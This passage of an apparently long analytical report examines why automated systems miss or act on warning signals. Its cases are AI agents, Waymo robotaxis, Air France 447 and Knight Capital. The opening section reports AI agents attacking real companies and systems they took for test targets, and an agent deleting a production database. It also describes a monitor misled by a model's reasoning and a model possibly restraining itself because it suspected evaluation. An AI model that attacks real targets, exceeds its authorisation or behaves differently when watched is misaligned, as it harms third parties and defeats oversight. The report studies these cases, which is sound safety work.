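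The Institute's 16 additions also included direct statements but did not stop Mythos 5, possibly because of where they appeared in the text. Anthropic tested a reminder that only the named systems were part of the exercise. The model stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing it had received, but in only 40% when three of its own turns had followed. The Institute placed its additions in a summary of past work, where they may have had less effect. This explanation is a conjecture, since the two incidents also differed in other ways.

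If this is right, an agent can lose a signal just by continuing to work. Repeating a task's limits right before a risky action should then work better than stating them once at the start. This may also be relevant to the Replit case, where Lemkin had given his instructions during a nine-day project.

### Which cases remain undecided

The three incidents Anthropic studied in depth do not all have the same explanation. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. The model attacked much less often when Anthropic added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, so its mistaken view of the setting explains much of its behaviour.

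An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. When it discovered the error, it stopped its attack. But in most of Anthropic's replays from nearby points, the model continued the attack, so mistaking the setting for a test may not fully explain its behavior.

| Case | Best-supported explanation | Evidence that would help to settle it |
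|---|---|---|
| Replit | Undecided between not noticing and carrying on | The exact text the model had when it deleted the database, and replays with the freeze repeated just before |
| Gemini | It did not notice, if there was anything to notice | The output of the command that failed |
| Philadelphia tip | Undecided | The model's reasoning before it sent the form, and replays that state that police read the tips |
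| Mythos 5, both incidents | It carried on, helped by biased reasoning that the setting was simulated | Replays that vary only where the evidence stands in the text |
| Opus 4.7 | It took a real company for part of the test | Replays that state outright that the company is not involved |
| Internal research model | It took the setting for a test, with some bias | More replays from the moment it discovered the error |

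The Philadelphia case might be the easiest to settle because the task was short and Anthropic has the records. If Haiku 4.5 read that detectives would follow up on each tip and still sent the form, neither inattention nor a belief that the site was a test would explain that well.

Another weakness of written reasoning as evidence is that it can mislead the software that monitors an agent. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after a run, and found that it would have missed the PyPI incident because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. The monitors that Anthropic now uses to block actions while an agent is working reliably caught such behaviour.

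Newer models have done better in these tests, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement over whether this is because of better training or greater awareness of being tested. In the Institute's replays, Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked, but its reasoning also mentioned more often that somebody might be assessing its behaviour. A model that suspects a test may attack because it takes the people around it for simulations, or hold back because it thinks researchers are judging its conduct. If Opus 5.5 held back for the second reason, the replays are a poor guide to what it would do in ordinary use.

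## False alarms, hindsight and what stopping would have cost

Most of the systems described so far had information that could have prevented the harm. It is tempting to conclude that they should have acted on it, but that conclusion needs four premises:

1. The designers could have recognised the signal as important before anyone knew the outcome.
2. The signal was rare in harmless situations.
3. A better response existed.
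4. There was enough time to carry it out.

Each premise can be false independently. An alarm may be clear and early but go off so often that responding every time is impractical. A system may also stop at the right moment and leave people no better off.

### Why signals look clear afterwards

After a crash, an investigator works back through the records, looking for warning signs. People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Searching this way adds to the bias because the investigator picks a few readings out of thousands and skips the days when the same readings appeared and no crash followed.

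Knight Capital's "Power Peg disabled" emails now seem to point to the cause, but staff would have had to notice them without knowing that anything was about to go wrong. The false altimeter reading on flight 1951 also looks more ominous now than it would have then. The same aircraft had recorded a false height about once every eight flights, and only one of those readings led to a crash.

Hindsight can also distort the proposed remedy by fitting it to a single crash. In Tempe, the software's classification of Elaine Herzberg alternated for about a second while the car could still have stopped. A rule to slow down after one second of alternating would take its threshold from that crash alone. Another pedestrian's classification might change only once, and a harmless bush's might change dozens of times. The rule would also have missed Cruise's collision with the bus, which the software had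 classified correctly. A rule that slows the car when an object keeps departing from its predicted path would cover both crashes and probably the towed pickup, so it is less likely to fit one crash by accident.

The best answer to the hindsight objection is to try the rule on ordinary operation:

1. State the rule using only information that the system had at the time.
2. Fix its thresholds.
3. Run it on records of ordinary days, when almost nothing went wrong.
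4. Count how often it fires, and estimate what all those responses would have cost.

Engineers can do this safely by running the rule in the background, where it records its alarms without controlling anything. Uber did only half of this test when it ran the Tempe data through its newer software, because data from one crash cannot show how often the software would brake unnecessarily on other trips.

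### Where counts of false alarms exist

For most of the incidents, the public record has no such count, or only part of one.

| Proposed rule | Evidence from ordinary operation | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Block the landing mode if the altimeters disagree (flight 1951) | 148 false heights in 1,143 flights of one aircraft | How many of them would have triggered the rule during an approach |
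| Slow down if an object's classification or path keeps changing (Tempe) | Uber reported no rise in false alarms with its revised software, at up to 25 mph on a one-mile loop | How often harmless objects would trigger the rule at normal speeds |
| Stop for water that may be too deep (San Antonio) | No public count | How often the cars detect such water, and how often they could have crossed it |
| Sell more slowly when buy orders disappear (Flash Crash) | Tests on simulated markets and a small set of real data | How often the rule would fire on ordinary days |
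| Block orders beyond what the customer asked for (Knight) | No public count, but a correct router should almost never trigger it | Confirmation from Knight's own records |
| Pause if a target may be real (AI agents) | Replays of incidents, and invented scenarios | How often agents would pause during ordinary work |

The altimeter rule would pass even if it fired often. When it blocked the landing mode, the pilots would presumably have to close the thrust levers by hand, which is a small burden on an approach. The Knight rule passes because it would hardly ever fire. The rules for Tempe and San Antonio are harder to judge because they might fire often and each response has real drawbacks.

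Trading firms could probably measure false alarms most easily, because they can rerun a stopping rule on years of recorded orders. A car developer would need to keep enough sensor data from uneventful trips to do the same, and outsiders cannot examine that data.

### How rare dangers make most alarms false

A detector can be accurate and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. In an invented example, a fleet of cars has a million encounters with other road users, 10 of them dangerous. A detector that catches 90% of the dangerous encounters and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the harmless ones would produce 9 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones.

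| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 9 | About 1,000 | About 1,009 |
| No alarm | 1 | About 998,990 | About 998,991 |

Only one alarm in 112 is real. Making the detector sensitive enough to catch all 10 dangers would only raise that to one in 101. To make half the alarms real, engineers would have to cut the false alarms from about 1,000 to nine.

Requiring a second detector to agree, as Tesla did with camera and radar, can prevent many false alarms. If the second detector is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first's, the pair will catch about eight of the 10 dangers and raise about one false alarm, so about eight in nine alarms will be real. But the signals in Tempe were not independent, because each change of classification also disrupted the forecast.

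Knowing about the wider situation also helps. Suppose that during a storm 1,000 encounters in a million are dangerous instead of 10. The original detector would give 900 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so nearly half of its alarms would be real. The flash flood warnings in San Antonio could have provided this kind of information.

### When a response is worth its cost

An alarm that is usually false may still deserve a response. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real once the alarm has gone off, *C* the cost of responding, and *H* the harm that the response would prevent if the danger is real. The system pays *C* every time it responds and prevents an average of *p* × *H*. Responding is worthwhile if

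*p* × *H* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* ÷ *H*.

*H* includes only the harm that the response would prevent, which may be much less than the total. If the cost arises only when the alarm is false, the threshold becomes *C* ÷ (*C* + *H*), which is almost the same when *C* is much smaller than *H*.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a collision does 10,000 units of harm. Slowing down causes 10 units of harm through delay and slight risk, and prevents half the collision's harm on average. Hard braking prevents 90% of it but causes 150 units, mainly because another vehicle may hit the car from behind.

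| Response | Cost | Harm prevented if the danger is real | Probability needed | Average gain per alarm if 1 in 112 is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 10 | 5,000 | 0.2% | +35 |
| Brake hard | 150 | 9,000 | 1.7% | −70 |

One in 112 is about 0.9%, so the same alarm justifies slowing down but not hard braking. Even above 1.7%, slowing is the better choice until the probability reaches 3.5%, where the extra harm that hard braking prevents outweighs its added drawbacks.

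When the false alarm rate is unknown, the calculation still gives a limit that a developer can check against its own records. With these figures, slowing down is worthwhile as long as the detector raises a false alarm in fewer than about 0.45% of harmless encounters. For hard braking, the limit is about 0.05%.

This reasoning supports some restraint before violent manoeuvres, which was the aim of Uber's one-second delay, but it does not justify the car tracking Herzberg for more than four seconds before the delay began without slowing for her.

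In the San Antonio flood, *H* was close to zero for slowing down unless the car used the extra time to stop.

### Cars that braked for nothing

Figures on unneeded braking give some idea of the effects of false alarms. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closed a four-year investigation into 695,000 Tesla cars that had slowed suddenly while cruise control, Autopilot or FSD was on. Tesla and the agency had received about 25,900 reports between them. Many described sunny weather and shadows on a fast road, with no vehicle ahead in the lane. The cars typically lost 10 to 20 mph in one to three seconds, and drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking.

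The agency identified no collisions. If each reported slowdown had carried a collision risk of one in 8,600, the chance of seeing none would have been only about 5%, so the true risk was probably lower. A loss of 15 mph in two seconds is a deceleration of about 3.4 m/s². Moderate braking at close to that rate, begun 3.8 seconds before impact, would have stopped or nearly stopped the Uber car.

This supports the case for slowing down on weak evidence, but the Tesla drivers could cut a false slowdown short, which nobody can do in an empty robotaxi. The reports also do not show how often the cars slowed for no reason, because many drivers never complain and NHTSA gave no mileage to compare the reports with. The agency closed the case because of the "low demonstrated hazard", but added that closing it was not a finding that no defect existed.

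In April 2024 NHTSA stepped up an investigation into Honda CR-Vs and Accords whose automatic emergency braking activated for no apparent reason. The investigation covered nearly three million vehicles, according to Newsday. Reports from all sources included 47 crashes and 93 incidents with injuries that may be related to the problem. Honda suggested that some customers had not understood the system's limits. In July 2026, however, American Honda told dealers in its *Product Update* (2026) that "software programming issues" could cause unexpected deceleration in some of these models, and offered new software.

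Of the 1,294 complaints that drivers sent directly to NHTSA about the Hondas, 31 (2.4%) alleged a crash. None of the 1,182 about the Teslas did, although about 28 would have at Honda's rate. People who crash are more likely to complain, so 2.4% overstates the risk of a single false activation, but that bias should affect both makes. The most likely explanation for the difference is that emergency braking is more abrupt than a cruise control slowdown. The comparison is rough, however, because the systems also work in different traffic, so it cannot isolate the effect of braking force. A separate NHTSA investigation, *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*, lists three crashes and eight injuries among about 295,000 Honda Insights and Passports.

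Regulators have to limit both kinds of error. A federal rule that NHTSA issued in 2024 requires new cars to brake for vehicles and pedestrians in a series of tests, and has a separate requirement on false activation. A few test scenes cannot show how often a car will brake unnecessarily over years of ordinary driving.

In November 2026 NHTSA proposed to give large carmakers until September 2031 to comply with its automatic emergency braking rule, two years longer than before. Its *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* explains that current systems still struggle at high speed and in poor light. The agency also asked for data on false braking and the risks of unexpected braking, which suggests that it finds its present figures inadequate. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes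 a safety group's objection that the delay "further imperils" road users. Both positions depend partly on the missing data, since waiting would mean more deaths if the systems already prevent many more crashes than they cause.

### The San Francisco power cut

A robotaxi can wait at a junction and ask a person whether to proceed, which is less drastic than braking hard. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reported that the cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark signals that day. Waymo had introduced these requests "out of an abundance of caution" in its early deployment, when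 its fleet was much smaller.

According to Waymo's (2026) filing with California's utilities commission, the first lights went out around noon but caused the cars no notable problems for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal. Replies took longer, and some cars waited at dark junctions, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Even a modest increase in demand can turn a remote assistance team's quick replies into long delays. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 staff each need 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 40 a minute. At 30 requests a minute, most cars wait only briefly. At 50 a minute, the backlog grows by 10 cars every minute, and after half an hour 300 cars are waiting. The next car to ask will wait seven and a half minutes. The real numbers may have been quite different. Waymo declined to tell the city how many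 remote staff it had for each car.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. This suggests few cars faced an obstacle they could not pass, although Waymo noted that the total includes ordinary traffic delays and other stops unrelated to dark signals.

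SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reported that at least three Waymo cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. Staff or first responders had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases. The authority also wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but that is probably the number of stops, not cars, since Waymo had only 829 cars in the area.

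At a city hearing, Waymo's product director Chinmay Jain cited the system's "cautious approach" to dark signals as part of the difficulty, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. His view fits the timing, because Waymo had about five hours between the first dark signals and the surge in requests.

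The power cut also shows that a useful count of false alarms has to include the worst days as well as ordinary ones. On an ordinary day, Waymo would have found the requests manageable, and it said that the approach had worked in smaller power cuts. But a single power cut can lead hundreds of cars to send requests at once, and each request is then more disruptive because it lengthens the wait for the other cars.

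Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in these requests, and it can now mark a region as blacked out so that cars there ask less often. These changes would not help if the communications network failed too. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, published a commentary calling for emergency plans that allow for lost communications and overwhelmed remote staff.

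Cars that stop can cause similar trouble in other conditions. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reported in November that several Waymo cars had caused traffic jams because they could not get through flooded streets. Waymo paused its San Francisco service during the storm. Blocking a street is far better than driving into a creek, but hundreds of robotaxis in one city can block many streets.

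### Air France 447 and the limits of handing over

The third premise is that a better response existed, which is easy to assume when that response is to stop or call a human. In the Flash Crash, a trading halt probably helped the futures market, but pauses by individual firms left fewer buyers for shares. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so its automation can only continue or hand over to the pilots.

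Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Its automation had handed control to the pilots. According to the final report by France's air accident investigators, the BEA, ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the readings became inconsistent. At 2:10:05 a.m. UTC the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control, and the flight controls switched to a mode with fewer protections.

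The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and the two co-pilots were flying in cloud and slight turbulence. One of them took the controls and raised the nose. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but he kept pulling the nose up. By the time the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft had stalled and was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. It hit the sea at 2:14:28.

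The speed on the left-hand display was wrong for only 29 seconds. The crew had a procedure for unreliable airspeed, but the BEA found they never connected it with what they were seeing. They also failed to recognise the stall. The stall warning may have made this harder, because it stopped when the measured speeds fell so low that the system treated them as invalid. When the pilot later lowered the nose, which was the right direction, the speeds became valid and the warning started again.

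On flight 1951, the autothrottle kept working with a false height that other data contradicted. On flight 447, the automation disconnected when the speed readings contradicted each other, and the outcome was worse. Disconnecting only transferred the problem to two people, who had to work out what was wrong while flying the aircraft by hand. That does not mean the autopilot should have carried on as before, since it had lost the reliable airspeed it needed.

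A more gradual handover might have worked better. The automation could have given the crew a clear warning that the speeds disagreed and briefly held the wings level and the nose steady while they found the procedure. The speeds came back after half a minute, so this would probably have saved the flight. But this proposal relies on hindsight, so it needs the same test as the rules for cars. Engineers would have to try it on other flights with blocked probes, including any where the readings stayed wrong for much longer or holding the nose steady was unsafe.

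### Whether there was time to act

Waiting for more certainty often leaves less time to act. In Tempe, by the time better evidence was available, moderate braking was no longer enough. Slowing early reduces this problem because gentler responses remain possible while the software gathers more evidence.

The time needed also depends on who has to act. Software can begin braking in a fraction of a second. The Uber operator got 0.2 seconds of warning, while the crew of flight 447 had more than four minutes but never made the right diagnosis. Knight Capital's staff had 45 minutes and could have switched off the router without diagnosing the problem.

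At Delray Beach, only immediate full braking could have stopped the car once the truck entered its lane. A system needs strong evidence before braking that hard, because doing so by mistake is dangerous. The type of road was weaker evidence of danger, but it was enough to justify blocking Autopilot beforehand, when no braking was needed.

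## Whether repairs after one incident prevented the next

A developer who has investigated an incident knows which signal the system lost, so hindsight is a smaller problem when repairing that particular fault. The harder question is whether the repair also covers the next incident, which is rarely an exact repeat. There are three kinds of repair:

1. Teach the system the particular case. Waymo did this in November 2025, when it made staying still for a school bus more important than clearing the way.
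2. Keep the system out of the conditions in which the case arises, for instance by barring robotaxis from freeways.
3. Give the system a cautious response to anything it cannot interpret, such as slowing down, stopping or asking a person. The system does not have to recognise the case, only that something does not fit.

The most common repair is to teach the system to handle the situation that caused the incident. This is also the easiest repair to test, because the developer can replay the incident. But the system can still fail in a very similar situation. After a Tesla drove under a trailer at Williston, the company changed its warnings and its use of radar, but a newer Tesla still drove under a trailer at Delray Beach.

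### School buses after the November 2025 update

Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the school bus incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing its software update on 17 November 2025. Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers at handling stopped school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo cars to find out whether the update had worked.

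Most of the Waymo school bus incidents that NHTSA counted came after the software update, so the update was not a complete repair. It may still have made incidents less frequent, because the period after it was much longer. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the update was complete. Nearly a year then passed before NHTSA opened the query, or roughly 35 weeks excluding school holidays. Even if incidents had become three-quarters less frequent, about half of them would have come after the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that NHTSA has kept its total confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate how much the frequency changed.

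The Austin school district had recorded 19 illegal passes by 20 November, about one and a half per school week. The total was 24 by mid-January, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026). Excluding the holidays, the five additional passes in the first two months work out to about one a week. The numbers are too small to show whether the rate fell, but they do not suggest a large improvement.

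In an email of 24 November, published as *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), Tanya Topka of NHTSA asked Waymo whether it had complied, or planned to comply, with the district's demand to take its cars off the road at school times. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Waymo instead met school officials and worked with them to collect data on buses. Waymo tested its software on the district's buses in December, but its cars continued to pass stopped school buses in January.

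Later changes may have worked better. Waymo said in November 2026 that it had received no citations since March, but a car can pass a bus without being cited. Sources also differ on the number of citations. The Washington Times reported 20 from the Austin district by 5 December 2025, but according to Bot Mutiny, NHTSA's summary lists only eight.

### The remote worker who answered "No"

One of the January incidents shows why the update was not enough. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a school bus was stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped for the bus and sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Novi, Michigan,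 answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while children were boarding, but hit nobody.

The original fault was a conflict between two rules in the car's software. This time the car stopped, registered uncertainty and sent a question to a person, a general response that could cover many unforeseen situations. The person gave the wrong answer, and the car acted on it.

The NTSB has not yet explained why the worker answered "No". The worker may have had a poor view of the bus, too little time or too little training. But the car's cameras had detected enough to prompt the question, and the bus's stop arms were still out when the car moved. A safer design would treat a remote worker's answer as one more piece of evidence. If the answer contradicts what the car can detect, the car could wait or send the question to a second person. The wait would usually be short, since a school bus tends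 to move on within a minute or so.

Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo moved. Waymo's claim to be better than human drivers around school buses could therefore be true even though its cars kept breaking the law.

### Closed freeway lanes after the June 2026 update

After its cars drove into freeway construction zones in April and May 2026, Waymo improved their recognition of the zones, temporarily restricted freeway driving, and made the cars slow down when in doubt. It also changed its operations to avoid planned construction. Despite these changes, incidents involving closed lanes happened again in the autumn.

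| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo installs the update; freeway driving begins to resume on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight closed-lane incidents |
| 9 November | Three cars enter a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame, California |
| 10 November | A car tries to pass a police traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco |
| 11 November | California's ban on Waymo freeway driving takes effect |
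| 17 November | The ban becomes public, and Waymo confirms a pause in its other markets |
| 19 November | Waymo files two recalls |

The counts come from the new recall documents, as summarized in Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). Sources give different dates for the last two incidents. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates the Burlingame closure to 5 November and the traffic break to 6 November. The recall documents date the three entries to 9 November, and Rivers places the traffic break one day later. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on 17 November, places both incidents in the previous week, which fits the later dates.

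Eleven incidents in 40 days is a similar rate to the 13 entries in 38 days that led to the June recall. The comparison is crude because it does not account for the number of freeway miles the cars drove or closures they met. It is also unclear whether the cars avoided closed lanes from July to September or Waymo only began its count on 1 October. Still, the same kind of failure recurred often enough to show that the June update had not solved the problem.

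The rule to slow down in a possible construction zone is harder to judge because news accounts of the recall do not give the cars' speeds. The rule was meant to make an entry less dangerous, so cars could have followed it and still appear in the count. If they entered slowly, the rule worked as a backup, but if they entered at full speed, the software probably had not detected a possible zone and so never triggered the rule.

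Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 closed-lane incidents, but so few events are weak evidence that the risk was low. Even if each entry had carried an almost one-in-four chance of a collision, there would still have been a 5% chance of no collisions.

### The police traffic break and the freeway ban

In a traffic break, police cars drive slowly across the lanes of a freeway to hold back the traffic behind them, usually so crews can clear something from the road ahead. During one on Interstate 280, a Waymo car tried to get past the California Highway Patrol vehicles. According to Rivers, it drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked that too. Potter describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

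A rolling closure has no cones or signs, so better recognition of construction zones would not help with it. Waymo's June update had also improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles, but according to the recall filing that NHTSA published, the improvement applied when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone. It would not have taken effect if the software classified the road as an ordinary stretch of freeway.

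The car had evidence that it should not pass, since police vehicles were moving across its path and other traffic was staying behind them. A rule against overtaking emergency vehicles that are holding back traffic would cover a rolling closure, an accident scene and many kinds of roadworks. It would sometimes delay a car unnecessarily, such as when a police car is just driving slowly, but the delay would usually be short.

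The next day, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from testing or operating driverless cars on the state's freeways. It called the repeated entries into construction zones "an imminent hazard to public safety" and told KQED that the entries had continued despite the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents. Waymo then paused freeway service in its other markets to "evaluate our performance", according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). The company planned to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

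Keeping cars off freeways prevents these incidents only while the restriction lasts. Waymo had already lifted its own restrictions twice in 2026, and new incidents followed both times, so the important decision is when to let the cars back. The DMV wants Waymo to show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards, which goes beyond the June update. A better test than replaying the Burlingame closure, which would not be enough, would use closures that Waymo's engineers had not seen while writing the software.

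### The two recalls of 19 November

One Waymo recall covers cars that enter a closed freeway lane and continue along it. Waymo was still working on the remedy when it filed the recall, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). In the meantime, it is keeping its cars off freeways.

The other recall concerns junctions where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the defect as failing to stay stopped for hand signals, so the car probably moved off once it could no longer detect the officer. Waymo finished installing a fix on 6 November, nearly two weeks before it filed the recall.

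This resembles the original school-bus fault, in which a car stopped for a signal and then moved off too early. The mechanisms differ, since the bus signals were still in view and the officer was not. But a general rule could have covered both: a car that has stopped on someone's instruction should stay stopped until it has positive evidence that the instruction has ended, and losing sight of the officer is not such evidence. Waymo's 2025 correction prioritized staying still specifically for school buses, so it did not prevent this incident.

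Sources also differ on how many cars the recalls cover. Rivers gives 4,488, apparently for each recall, including cars with the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's system. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871. The June recall had that same figure and covered only fifth-generation cars able to drive on freeways without a human, so the report probably repeated an old number, and 4,488 is more likely to be right.

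### Whether the flood limits held

After a flood swept away one of its cars in San Antonio in April 2026, Waymo stopped driving when and where faster roads were more likely to flood. It is too early to say whether this worked. Another Waymo car later stalled at a flooded spot in Austin in early May, and several blocked streets in San Francisco during a storm in November because they could not get through.

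Those incidents show that the limits did not keep cars away from all floodwater, but Waymo had not designed them to. The limits apply to faster roads, where the software would slow down without stopping. A car stuck on a flooded city street is a nuisance, but it may mean that the software stopped when it should. The real test would be a flash flood on a faster road that Waymo's weather controls had not anticipated. If no car has encountered one, the lack of another loss is little evidence of how the software would behave.

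### Knight Capital's loss in October 2011

Narrow repairs also occur outside the car industry. Knight Capital lost nearly $7.5 million through a different system ten months before its router lost more than $460 million. According to the SEC's 2013 order, Knight had used artificial data over a weekend to test its disaster recovery before the smaller loss. When trading began on Monday morning, one of its market-making desks was still using the test data to generate real price quotes.

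Knight made three changes:

- It limited the system to market hours.
- It made the system stop quoting after a trade.
- It added a check of the test data to its disaster recovery checklist.

These were sensible repairs to that system, and the second was fairly general, because stopping after one trade limits the damage from bad quotes whatever their cause. But Knight applied it only to the system that had failed, and did not ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders or how it would stop them. The SEC concluded that Knight had limited itself to "changes designed to prevent the exact problem at hand from recurring".

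The router could not have used the same rule, because it often needed many trades to fill one order. An equivalent rule would have stopped it once it had bought all the shares the customer wanted. To see the need for that rule, Knight would have had to look beyond the test data and recognize that a faulty system could keep trading with nothing to stop it.

In its first review under the SEC's market access rule, Knight mainly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The firm also left the market-making desk out of its written description of controls until July 2012, nine months after the desk's loss and weeks before the firm's much larger loss.

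The settlement required Knight to hire an independent consultant for a broader review of how it developed and installed software, how it controlled its routers, and how staff should respond to incidents. The consultant also had to examine whether limits on the whole firm's exposure could block orders automatically. Such a limit works for faults nobody has imagined because it depends only on the size of the positions, whatever caused them.

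### Why one repair leaves other cases

A narrow repair may do little to prevent the next incident. As a hypothetical example, suppose a robotaxi handles 100 kinds of rare situation badly, and each kind occurs once in 50 million miles. A fleet that drives two million miles a week would encounter each kind about every 25 weeks, or four of these situations a week in total. Completely repairing one kind would lower the total to 3.96 a week.

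Repairing one kind of incident helps much more if that kind is far more common than the others. If a single fault caused half the incidents, repairing it would halve the total. This is a good reason to repair known cases first, and Waymo's correction of the conflict between its two school-bus rules may have removed a large share of those violations. But if a developer keeps repairing individual cases and the total barely changes, most of the risk lies in situations it has not yet encountered.

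A general response can cover many of the 100 kinds at once, but it needs a reliable sign that something is wrong and an action that suits most of them. It can fail even when the car detects its own uncertainty. In Austin, the remote worker gave a wrong answer, and during the San Francisco power cut, too many cars requested help at once.

### What Waymo's crash figures measure

In disputes about its safety, Waymo points to its overall record. Potter reports that the company claims 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries than cars driven by humans. The figures cover "rider-only" miles, driven without a human behind the wheel. Waymo called the recent freeway events "largely isolated incidents".

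Figures of this kind compare two rates. The developer divides its number of crashes by the miles its cars have driven, does the same for human drivers on comparable roads, and calculates

reduction = 1 − (robotaxi crashes per mile ÷ human crashes per mile).

A 95% reduction means that Waymo's cars would have about five serious crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have 100. The result depends on the choice of human benchmark, including which roads and crashes it counts, and Waymo is evaluating its own product. Serious crashes are also rare, so chance has a large effect. If five were expected, two or nine would not be surprising. But the benchmark would have to be badly wrong to make a real increase in serious crashes look like a 95% reduction.

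The figures can be correct and still contain almost no information about how the cars handle school buses or closed lanes, partly because they count only crashes. A car that passes a stopped bus or drives through a construction zone without hitting anyone adds miles but no crash, so it slightly improves the crash rate.

Rare situations also have little weight in an average. The next table again uses invented numbers, for serious crashes over the same distance.

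| | Human drivers | Robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary situations | 99 | 3 |
| Rare situations | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 5 |

These robotaxis have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers overall, but twice as many in rare situations. They may therefore be more dangerous than human drivers to someone like a road worker in a closed lane.

A large fleet makes rare failures look frequent. A person who drives 12,000 miles a year would encounter a once-in-a-million-miles situation about every 83 years, while a fleet that drives two million miles a week, as Waymo's did in October 2025, would encounter it about twice a week. NHTSA used similar reasoning after the first school-bus incident in Atlanta to judge that others were likely. Because the cars run the same software, several can also make the same mistake at one site, as three did near Burlingame.

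Waymo's safety record matters when deciding on restrictions. If its cars are much safer than human drivers on ordinary trips, taking them off the road could lead to more injuries, because some passengers would travel with human drivers instead. This is a strong argument against banning all driving but a weaker one against the freeway ban, which still allows service on other streets. Waymo's overall figures may also reflect mostly slower roads, because it began offering freeway rides to the public only in November 2025.

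To judge a repair, regulators need to know how many stopped school buses the cars met, and how many of those they passed illegally, before and after the update. The same counts for closed lanes would show whether the autumn incidents came from worse performance or from more driving near roadworks. Waymo's cars record what they detect, so the company could probably estimate both failure rates, but its records would miss any closure or bus signal that the software never recognised. Reports from school districts and road crews could supply some of the missing cases.
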